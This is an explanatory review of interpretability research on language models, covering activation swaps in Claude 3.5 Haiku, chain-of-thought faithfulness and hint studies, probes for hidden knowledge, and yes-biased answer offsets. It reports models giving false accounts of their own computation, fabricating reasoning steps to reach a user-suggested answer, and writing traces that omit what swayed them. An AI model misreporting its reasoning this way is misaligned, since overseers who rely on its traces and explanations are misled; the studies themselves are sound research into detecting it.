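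### What the swaps rule out

This kind of test goes back to Othello-GPT, a 2022 board-game model. When researchers edited its internal representation of the board, its predicted moves fitted the edited board, even if no legal game could reach that position. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues made such edits much simpler. But later critics found that Othello-GPT relied on narrow rules, and its world, unlike Haiku's, was small enough to write down in full.

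In the Haiku experiments, researchers could replace the model's internal state for Texas, and its answer changed to match. For these prompts, then, the model has a separate state for Texas that drives its behaviour. This counts against mimicry for the same reason as the Othello experiments. Mimicry requires only the right output, so if the model were only mimicking, we would have no reason to expect a state that could be replaced with this effect.

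Some evidence also suggests that such states carry over from one prompt to another. The California features came from a different prompt. When Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 language-independent features in the graphs were active in all three. The researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, and Haiku produced a suitable synonym in each language. But they had to make the new features six times as active as in that English prompt, which pushed the model well outside its normal range. None of these experiments tested whether a state persists through a long conversation.

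### A correct sum and a false explanation

Haiku also answers 36 + 59 correctly, but the graph shows it using parallel paths rather than the method people learn at school. One path works with rough sizes, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get something near 92. Another handles only the last digits, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95.

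Interventions in Haiku largely confirmed that the paths are separate. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size and added 9 to 9. The account is not exact, because suppressing the 9 gave 91 and the same reasoning predicts 92.

This is a patchwork of rules, much like the one critics found in Othello-GPT, but some of the rules are surprisingly general. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, Haiku had to predict the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. It effectively added 36 to a year ending in 9, just before the journal's founding, and got 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A table of memorised sums would probably not work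 across such different contexts.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer exchange and found the same parallel paths. The graph is incomplete, so it cannot rule out carrying. But the interventions show that the rough-size path matters, and Haiku's explanation leaves it out.

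So the same model has real inner steps and describes them falsely. The researchers attribute this to Haiku learning the two skills separately. It learned to add because training rewarded whatever computation produced correct sums, and it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in human text. Haiku's explanation of its method is therefore more likely to be mimicry than its sum is. Later experiments examined self-reports more directly. Some placed a concept in a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed it (concept injection), while others used a tool called the Jacobian lens to study which inner states a model can put into words.

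### Do reasoning traces mention what swayed the answer?

Haiku gave its explanation after the fact. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a reasoning trace or chain of thought, and this text might be more reliable because the model can use it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines a faithful trace as one that carries the prompt's influence on the answer:

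$$\text{prompt} \to \text{trace} \to \text{answer}$$

In an unfaithful trace, the prompt also affects the answer by a route that bypasses the text.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku's written reasoning matched its internal computation in some cases but not others. When it needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as it had written. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4, it worked backwards. The last step was to multiply by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 and reported the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku changed its written steps to reach the new one.

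Hint experiments test for this on a larger scale without looking inside the model. A researcher asks a question with and without a hint, keeps the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and counts how often the trace acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits the approach to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who biased models by, for example, attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations did not mention the cause. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Traces that did not acknowledge the hint were longer than those that did, so a long trace can still omit what influenced the answer.

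Young repeated this test on twelve open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with 498 multiple-choice questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so reasoning models do not always have low rates. Rates also varied with the kind of hint. When it was a user's stated opinion, models acknowledged it only 53.9% of the time. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 traces gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the results also depend on the method of classification. By a simple keyword count, models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that they recognise the influence and suppress it. Another explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave most things out.

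These studies treat a changed answer as evidence that a hint had an effect. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a probe trained to detect the hint's influence in the activations. When the probe detected that influence, the trace acknowledged the hint in 28.6% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and 23.1% for Gemma 2 9B. These rates are close to Claude's in 2025, despite the different models and method.

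Acknowledging an influence is also no sign of resisting it. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, told three small models that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a certain answer was right. All three sources raised the chance of that answer, and some traces openly appealed to the dog's intuition. The team then described a source that was right with probability $r$ on questions with four options, and otherwise equally likely to pick any wrong one. By Bayes' rule, such a hint should change the log-odds of the suggested answer by

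$$\log \frac{3r}{1-r}$$

This is zero when $r$ is 25%, because the source is only guessing, and negative below that. Yet the two models in this test, Qwen and Gemma, moved towards the suggested answer at 25%, and even when the source was never right. A trace that cites such a hint may faithfully report a bad reason. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) found something similar in models that also process images, where acknowledgement of a misleading cue could rise along with the errors the cue caused.

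### Is the answer settled before the trace begins?

A trace might mention every influence and still do no work, if the model has already settled on its answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes on the activations at the last token before the trace, in five models with up to nine billion parameters. The probes had to predict which of two answers the model would eventually give. For the largest model, Gemma 2 9B, the results were:

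| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging claims about sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The answer was easiest to predict where the trace helped least. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction while the model wrote often flipped the answer, and did so more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction. The model sometimes made up facts in the trace to fit the answer. In one example, it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and so judged an implausible sentence about him to be plausible.

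However, an answer that a probe can predict early may still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced Gemma's traces on the sports task with dots, 52% of the sampled answers changed, even though the probe had predicted them very well. On anachronisms, where the traces added almost nothing to accuracy, substituting a misleading trace changed more than half of the answers in every model. The early state seems to be a strong leaning that the text can still override. In a model trained specifically to reason, steering rarely flipped the answer.

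Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At successive points in each trace, they compared a probe's prediction of the final answer, the answer the model gave if they stopped it there, and the prediction of a second model that read only the text so far. On exam questions that mostly required recall, the probe and the interrupted model reached the final answer long before the second model could identify it. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's text and activations gained information about the answer at nearly the same rate. The difference between the two rates was 0.012, compared with 0.417 on the exam questions. For GPT-OSS, the difference was 0.227 on the science questions and 0.435 on the exam questions, so hard questions do not guarantee an informative trace.

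Even on the exam questions, some of the written reasoning reflected the model's internal state. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it was reconsidering or backtracking about half as often per step in traces where the probe's confidence was high throughout as in other traces. In one case the model leaned towards an answer that was correct in Python 2, then identified the question as being about Python 3, and its text and internal leaning both switched at around the same time. This fits earlier findings, cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs them to get the answer.

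Three other papers from 2026 suggest that a model can reach a decision before its visible reasoning ends. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that the most common mismatch across nine open-weight models was a trace that continued after the model had internally fixed its answer. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that probes could predict whether a model would call an external tool before any visible reasoning, and that steering those early activations could change the decision. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. It recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses, although the car has to be there to be washed. In a small sample, the activations leaned towards "walk" even in five of the six responses that ended up recommending the car. This result is preliminary because Jo read the activations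 with a second language model, whose accuracy depended heavily on how its question was worded.

Hong and colleagues compared the steps that models wrote with the steps that probes could find inside them. They used questions like the Dallas one, which require an intermediate fact. In 32% to 54% of cases, three models of eight to nine billion parameters wrote down an intermediate name, right or wrong, that the probe did not detect. The probe was applied at only two places in the text, so the models may have recalled some of these names elsewhere. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every model reaches the answer through Texas, as Haiku did.

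They also had the models multiply two-digit numbers by writing out two partial products and adding them. To test whether a model used what it wrote, they changed one partial product and checked whether the total changed accordingly. A probe trained on the results indicated that in 23.6% of cases, Qwen3-8B wrote partial products that added up correctly but got its answer some other way.

Finally, they rewarded the models for traces that agreed with the probes. With the best training method for each task, agreement rose by an average of 25.5% in relative terms. On the hints and the two-step questions, the models kept the same internal process but changed what they wrote about it. On multiplication, the models changed the calculation itself and began adding up the partial products they had written down.

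## Facts a model ranks correctly but never says

Hong and colleagues found that a model's written steps can differ from the steps it computes. A similar mismatch may occur with simple facts. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models store facts that they fail to state. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. It never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet a probe trained on its activations scored "Volvo Buses" above every wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge.

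Researchers had suspected for several years that models have knowledge their answers don't express. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether proposed answers were true, and found that the probability of "True" helped predict whether an answer was correct. In the same year Burns and colleagues looked for a signal of truth in activations without using labelled examples. Orgad and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to pick the best of 30 answers that a model had generated, and reported that a model may encode the correct answer while producing a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues object that such studies usually judge statements one at a time. A probe could do well at that by detecting that the model is unsure, and a model can be unsure of a wrong answer without knowing the right one.

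### Knowledge as a ranking

Their own definition compares answers to the same question. It needs a score $S$, which can be anything computed from the model that rates how good an answer is. The model's knowledge of a question $q$, relative to that score, is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde a) \in \Omega} \mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

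Here $\Omega$ is the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde a$, and the bracket is 1 if $a$ scores higher than $\tilde a$ and 0 if it doesn't. Random scores would give $K$ of about 0.5.

Suppose the question is who wrote *Middlemarch*. Two of the five candidate answers are correct, because George Eliot was the pen name of Mary Ann Evans. That makes six pairs. The scores in this table are invented:

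| Answer | Correct? | Answer probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Eliot | Yes | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Jane Austen | No | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Charlotte Brontë | No | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Elizabeth Gaskell | No | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Mary Ann Evans | Yes | 0.01 | 0.60 |

By answer probability, "George Eliot" ranks above all three wrong answers and "Mary Ann Evans" ranks above none, so three of the six pairs are in the right order and $K$ is 0.5. By the probe score, all six pairs are in the right order and $K$ is 1. This imaginary model's most probable answer is correct, so a model can have a low $K$ because it seldom uses one of the correct names, even if it gets the question right.

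A score is external if it uses only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, and internal if it can also use activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if

$$\bar K_{\text{internal}} > \max_{\text{external}} \bar K + \Delta$$

where $\bar K$ is the average over the facts and $\Delta$ is a margin large enough to make the difference statistically significant. Only the order of the scores counts, so a model that is merely too ready to call answers correct loses nothing by this measure.

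### A thousand attempts at each question

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions. The questions asked who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which record label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. Each question has a single clear answer that is hard to guess, unlike a question about capital cities, which has only about 200 possible answers. For each question, the team sampled 1,000 answers and had another language model mark them. For 64% of the questions, the reference answer was not among the samples, so the team added it by hand.

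They used three external scores: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and P(True), the probability that the model would label the answer correct when shown it. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's activations for the question and answer together. They trained the probe on 2,000 separate questions, all of which the model had answered correctly, and gave each question one right and one wrong answer. They reasoned that if they included other questions, the probe might learn to recognise questions the model can answer instead of telling right answers from wrong ones.

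The probe had a higher $K$ than any external score for every model and every kind of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, but was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, so the models could often recognise correct answers that they were unlikely to produce. On the Volvo question, answer probability ordered three of eight pairs correctly, P(True) five, and the probe all eight. Some of the probe's margins were thin, though. It scored "Volvo", which also counted as correct, at 0.080 and the incorrect "BMW Group" at 0.065.

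For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe scored the true answer above every wrong one, which counts as perfect knowledge by this measure, even though the model had never produced that answer. Under stricter conditions, which included a probability below 0.01 for the true answer, the figure was 7.2%.

The team then used the probe to choose among the sampled answers. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly:

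| How the answer was chosen | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Highest answer probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, with the true answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

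Choosing answers by probe raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7% on average, a relative improvement of 12%. The samples contained a correct answer for 44.3% of the questions, so the probe missed it in nearly half of those. Gemma had the largest gap in $K$ but the smallest gain from the probe. This is possible because $K$ rises with every pair ranked in the right order, but the chosen answer is wrong if even one wrong answer ranks above all the correct ones.

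### What the probe may have learned by itself

The comparison is uneven because the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions and the external scores weren't trained on any. An external score trained on the same labels might have narrowed the gap. The definition also requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, but Gekhman and colleagues tried only three.

The probe can't have learned the answers from its training, because the team removed overlapping facts. It also can't simply have learned to measure how probable an answer is. The right answers in its training set were the model's first choices, so a probe that tracked probability would have ranked the never-sampled answers near the bottom.

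The probe may have partly learned to recognise the wording of Wikidata, the database behind the questions, and this is harder to rule out. The right answers in its training set all matched that wording, while the wrong answers came from sampling at a high temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random. In the test, the true answers that the team added by hand also used Wikidata's wording, while the wrong answers came from the model. The probe gave the reference answer "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.465 and "Volvo" a score of 0.080. That could be because "Volvo Buses" is more exact, but a preference for Wikidata's wording would produce the same result. Adding wrong names from Wikidata to the candidates would help to separate the two explanations.

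There is some evidence that labels alone don't explain why probes do well. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) compared probes on Gemma 2 models with fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights, using the same number of labelled examples for both. The probes did better at every model size when judging text quality and common sense, though fine-tuning came much closer on common sense. But neither task required the model to recall an obscure fact.

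Better controls can also show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the model. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released copies saved throughout training. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is". When the largest Pythia model in the study was about 0.4% of the way through its training, a probe of its activations could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's own choice between the two verbs was still at chance. Probes trained on the words of the prompt alone, or on random numbers, stayed near chance, so the information was in the model's activations even though its output did not yet reflect it.

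They also give a simple explanation of how this can happen. A token's logit is the product of the final activations $h$ and a list of weights $w$ for that token, so the margin between the two verbs is

$$h \cdot (w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}})$$

The model's choice therefore depends on only one direction in its activations, while a probe can learn to read any direction. If the model encodes whether the subject is singular or plural along a different direction, a probe can find that information but the margin won't reflect it. In Pythia this gap was largest early in training, and on several tasks the outputs later caught up. The models in *Inside-Out* were fully trained, so it is unclear whether the same thing was happening in them.

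Another control is to train the probe on a different model's activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used activations from the question alone to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Probes on other models' activations did about as well as probes on the model's own. One reason is that on about 80% of the factual questions, both models were right or both were wrong. On questions that only one model got right, a model's own activations had a small advantage for facts and none for mathematics. In a version of the test that included a larger model, the advantage for facts was at most 0.034 in AUC, averaged over layers.

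*Inside-Out* avoids part of this problem by ranking answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty is the same for all of them. Testing how well a probe on Llama's activations ranks Gemma's answers would still be useful. If it did as well as a probe on Gemma's own activations, Gemma might still know the facts, because Llama might know them too. An untrained network would be a cleaner comparison because it knows no facts.

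Even with perfect controls, a probe would show only that the right ranking is decodable. *Inside-Out* included no intervention, so it did not test whether the model uses the information that the probe reads.

### Do activations track truth or recall?

A probe might also detect that a model associates an answer with the subject of the question, whether or not the answer is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by dividing errors into two kinds. If a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", the error draws on a strong association between Obama and Chicago. If it completes the same sentence about the little-known Brenda Johnston with "Portland", it is probably guessing.

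The researchers sorted the errors by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as associated. Llama 3 8B completed 3,506 of the 12,293 prompts correctly and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

Probes could distinguish correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUC of up to 0.93 for Llama and 0.92 for Mistral. For associated errors, the highest AUCs were 0.69 and 0.63. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline to answer instead of making unassociated errors, it declined in 82% of new cases. The same training on associated errors worked in only 33%. They conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, and are a much weaker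 sign of whether its answer is true.

On Llama's associated errors, the probability of the answer had an AUC of 0.49, which is no better than guessing, while the probe had an AUC of 0.69. This suggests that the activations contained some further information about truth. Cheang and colleagues also tested single answers that the model had generated, rather than ranking alternatives. In the Volvo example, BMW was the kind of wrong answer that a strong association produces, and the probe still ranked it near the bottom. One example can't show how often that happens, but researchers could check by grouping the wrong answers in *Inside-Out* by how strongly the model associates them with the subject, and calculating $K$ for each group.

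Probes have also been more accurate on artificial sentences than on what models write themselves. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments of Azaria and Mitchell, whose probes had failed on negated sentences. Many of the original false sentences came from swapping in a random value, as in "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". On these sentences, probes on Llama 2 7B averaged 83% accuracy at the best layer. When they replaced the false sentences with ones to which the model assigned about the same probability as the true ones, accuracy at the best layer averaged 77%. On the model's own answers to trivia questions, it averaged 59%.

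Servedio and colleagues made this last test deliberately hard by keeping only questions that the model got right in about half of its attempts, assuming that it knew something about the answer but was prone to error. This excluded questions that the model always got wrong, where *Inside-Out* found its most striking cases. They also used only two older models. The fall from 83% to 59% is a good reason to distrust probes tested on artificial sentences, but it counts less against *Inside-Out*, which used wrong answers that the models themselves had generated.

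The definition in *Inside-Out* averages $K$ over every wording of a question, but the experiment used only one wording of each to save computing power. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that internal signals of truth weakened after superficial changes to the input, across several model families and probing methods. So a model that ranks the answers perfectly for one wording might not do so for another.

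### Facts that surface in another context

Some facts that a model fails to state when asked directly may appear in its output under other conditions. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for stored facts without examining activations. They gave models the beginning of a Wikipedia passage and checked whether the models could supply the next fact, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig. They then asked four separate questions about the same fact, two of them in reverse, from the venue to the band.

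By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of 2,150 facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. Part of that gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but counted as known only if it passed all four questions. All but one of the models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but reversed questions were no harder when the models could pick the answer from a list. This resembles the advantage of P(True) over answer probability in *Inside-Out*. Calderon and colleagues suggest that what looks like hidden knowledge may be stored facts that the model can recall only in the right context.

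Reasoning before answering was one way to provide that context. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts they had not stored. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit in *Thinking to Recall*, using the four kinds of question from *Inside-Out*. They sampled up to 100 answers per question from models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. With reasoning on, the models found correct answers that they missed with it off, even though few of the questions required more than one step.

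Some of the benefit of reasoning apparently came from the additional computation that extra tokens allowed, regardless of their content. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on these questions was 55.4%, compared with 45.7% without reasoning. The content of the reasoning also helped. The researchers extracted the related facts from a reasoning trace, removed any statement of the answer, and gave the model only that list with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit, measured by how often at least one of the sampled answers was correct. But when some of the facts the model had produced were false, its final answer was more likely to be false too.

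These results make it more plausible that a model can store a fact, fail to produce it in a thousand direct answers, and still have that fact affect what it says. But neither study tested the three models from *Inside-Out*, so it is unknown whether reasoning would have led Gemma to "Volvo Buses".

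## A model that answers yes to everything

*Inside-Out* found a gap between what a model ranks correctly and what it says, but did not trace where the information is lost. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) traced the loss on a simpler task in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked it to answer YES if the conclusion followed and NO if it didn't. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and a single edit had made each of the others invalid. The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so it got exactly half right.

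Reordering the two options changed none of the answers. When the researchers negated the question, so that NO became the right answer for valid conclusions, the model still mostly answered YES, and most of the few NO answers it gave were wrong.

### From probe to margin to answer

Most of the edits reversed a statement, for example by adding "not". Others kept the words but changed who did what. In one case, the premises implied that an application builds successfully and a module has passed its tests, and the invalid version swapped the application and the module.

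The researchers trained a probe on the model's activations for 29 of the 30 argument patterns in the data, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every pattern. The probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. When the invalid conclusions used almost the same words as the valid ones, the AUC was still 0.897.

Some of this signal is unrelated to logic, because a conclusion edited so that it no longer follows often sounds odd by itself. When the researchers removed the premises from the prompt, the AUC was still 0.817. But on edits that swapped who did what, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. So the activations contain information about whether a conclusion follows, mixed with information about whether it sounds plausible.

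The logit margin, which is the score for YES minus the score for NO, had an AUC of 0.887 and can be computed without training a probe. Most of the information is therefore still present when the model scores its two options, and is lost only when it picks one. If expressed knowledge includes output probabilities, this model expresses most of what the probe can detect, but a user who sees only the word YES learns nothing from the answer.

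### How an offset hides a good ranking

The model answers YES whenever the margin is above 0, no matter how far above. In the experiment all 1,200 margins were above 0, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above it. An invented example with ten conclusions shows the effect:

| | Margins | Margins minus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid conclusions | 6.3, 5.7, 5.3, 4.9, 4.1 | 1.7, 1.1, 0.7, 0.3, −0.5 |
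| Invalid conclusions | 5.1, 4.3, 3.9, 3.5, 2.9 | 0.5, −0.3, −0.7, −1.1, −1.7 |

The original margins average 4.6 and have a standard deviation of about 1, so the offset is the same as in the experiment. To find the AUC, we compare every valid conclusion with every invalid one, which makes 25 pairs. Each of the top three valid conclusions scores higher than all five invalid ones, the fourth scores higher than four, and the last scores higher than three. The valid conclusion therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.88.

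The ranking is good, but even the lowest margin, 2.9, makes YES about 18 times as probable as NO, so the model says YES to all ten and gets five right. If we subtract 4.6 from every margin, the order and the AUC stay the same, but the model says YES to four of the five valid conclusions and only one of the invalid ones, so it gets eight right.

The offset changes so many answers because it is large compared with the spread of the margins. If their standard deviation were 50 instead of 1, subtracting 4.6 would change very few answers.

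### What one number and four examples can repair

Villuri and colleagues made the same correction to the real margins. They chose a single threshold using 29 of the 30 argument patterns, applied it to the remaining one, and repeated this for each pattern. The threshold was close to 2.93 each time, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. The median margin worked equally well as a threshold, and using it requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid. A single number can't contain information about which of 1,200 conclusions are valid, so that information must have come from the model. This makes the correction better evidence of the model's knowledge than a probe, which has many weights to fit.

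Putting four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect. The average margin moved from 4.64 standard deviations above 0 to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The AUC of the margin barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893 on the conclusions used in this test, so the examples mostly moved the model's threshold rather than teaching it logic. The order of the margins did change somewhat, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between the margins with and without examples. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any threshold on the original margins achieved, so the reasoning probably improved the ranking as well.

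The version of Qwen3-0.6B from before chatbot training already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations and said YES nearly every time, so its tendency to say YES did not start with being trained to be agreeable. The equivalent version of the 4-billion-parameter model had almost no offset.

To see whether offsets also explain why small changes to a prompt affect accuracy, the researchers tested five models from three families with different phrasings, answer words and option orders. In the 90 combinations where the answer words had their ordinary meanings, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Once the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance. This is partly arithmetic, because a big enough offset makes any model give the same answer every time. More informatively, the ranking changed much less than the accuracy did. For Qwen3-4B,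 fitting one number to each prompt cut the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts from 10.7 percentage points to 2.2.

### When the ranking itself goes wrong

The same correction failed in many of the remaining 30 combinations, which used arbitrary symbols such as "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one. With one order of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, which means it ranked valid and invalid conclusions almost perfectly backwards. No threshold can fix that. The model could apparently tell valid conclusions from invalid ones but attached the wrong letters to them.

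Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, found a related problem in larger models. They asked four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters whether a proposed answer was correct, then changed what the reply meant, either by asking whether the answer was *incorrect* or by making "No", "False" or "0" stand for "correct". Across these four changes, the AUC of the models' verdicts fell by 0.127 on average, a drop that an offset can't cause. A probe trained on the ordinary question did equally badly.

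The researchers then compared the activations for the same input under different instructions. The differences lay mostly along a few directions, typically eight, which they removed from the probe. This raised the probe's AUC from 0.650 to 0.802 on the question of whether the answer was incorrect. A probe trained directly on that question reached 0.805. Another version of the probe, trained to predict a model's ordinary verdicts, could still predict them from activations recorded under the negated question, even for inputs where the model's two verdicts conflicted (AUC 0.953).

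So a model's judgement can stay stable when a change of instructions disrupts its answer. Some evidence suggests that the judgement also drives the answer. Pushing the activations along the original probe's direction at a middle layer shifted the verdict as expected, while pushing them along random directions had almost no effect. Jang and colleagues leave open whether an experimenter could change the judgement and its expression separately.

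### A different failure at 8 billion parameters

The larger Qwen3 models did not say YES to everything, but the largest gave worse answers than the middle one:

| | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Accuracy when only YES or NO is allowed | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy of the model's free reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
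| Accuracy with one fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8-billion-parameter model's threshold was fine, but 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO, and the researchers counted those as wrong. It answered 93.7% of the rest correctly. Anyone who looked only at free replies would have concluded that the larger model was worse at logic.

The probe's advantage over the margin shrank to about 0.01 in the two larger models. The probe was still right on 63% of the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong.

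### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues use the two AUCs to work out why a model's answers carry no information:

| Regime | Probe | Margin | What would recover the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High AUC | High AUC | A different threshold |
| Concealed | High AUC | AUC near 0.5 | Access to the activations |
| Absent | Low AUC | Low AUC | Nothing, as far as a linear probe can tell |

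Miscalibration and concealed knowledge can occur in the same model. On the logic task, the 0.6-billion-parameter model was mostly miscalibrated, but the probe also detected a small amount of knowledge that the margin did not show.

This method would be worthless if it found hidden verdicts everywhere, so the researchers built a task that the model might be unable to do. An ant starts in the middle of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up, and the model has to judge whether a stated final position is right. Every false position was the true end of another path of the same length. This removed the plausibility clue that had helped on the logic task, and a probe given only the stated position scored exactly 0.500.

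The 0.6-billion model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the AUC was 0.538 for its margin and 0.581 for the probe, so there was almost nothing to recover. On paths of two or three moves, the AUCs were 0.587 and 0.704. Apparently the model could partly work out the short paths, but the margin didn't reflect everything it had worked out. Calling the information "absent" on the long paths is still slightly too strong, since a linear probe can miss information that the activations encode in some other way. But the control shows that training a probe on a model that always answers YES does not automatically produce a hidden verdict.

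### Does an offset explain the gap in *Inside-Out*?

Villuri and colleagues claim that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Their experiments support this for yes-or-no questions about a single conclusion, but *Inside-Out* ranked several answers to the same question and evaluated only their order. A constant offset leaves that order unchanged, so it can't by itself explain why the probe ranked answers better than the output scores did. A bias that varied between answers could explain it, for example if a model were more likely to call long names correct, but no single threshold would fix that bias.

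A badly measured output score could also create a gap. Guo, Zhang and colleagues examined the default P(True) score in lm-polygraph, a software library for measuring models' uncertainty, in *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026). This score is the probability that the model's next word is "True". But the three Qwen3 models tested were usually about to write an answer letter or an option label, and typically gave "True" and "False" a combined probability far below one in a million. Averaged over the three models, the score was no better than chance on exam questions and worse than chance on trivia. Comparing "True" with "False" at the same position raised its AUC to 0.660 on the exam questions and 0.860 on the trivia. A probe would have looked much better than the default score even if it had found no hidden knowledge. P(True) was the best output score in *Inside-Out*, so it's unlikely to have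 failed this badly there.

The stronger challenge comes from another experiment by Villuri and colleagues, in which models wrote their own conclusions instead of judging supplied ones. Probes seemed to predict which conclusions were correct, but so did ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness. For the 4-billion-parameter model, under strict marking, the surface features had an AUC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. The surface features did well because these models often failed by writing fragments, which anyone could recognise without looking at activations.

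The share of conclusions marked correct also depended on the marking method, at 15.7% when judged by keyword overlap and 5.5% when two other language models judged strictly. Keyword overlap depends partly on how an answer looks, so a probe can score well against such labels by tracking appearance.

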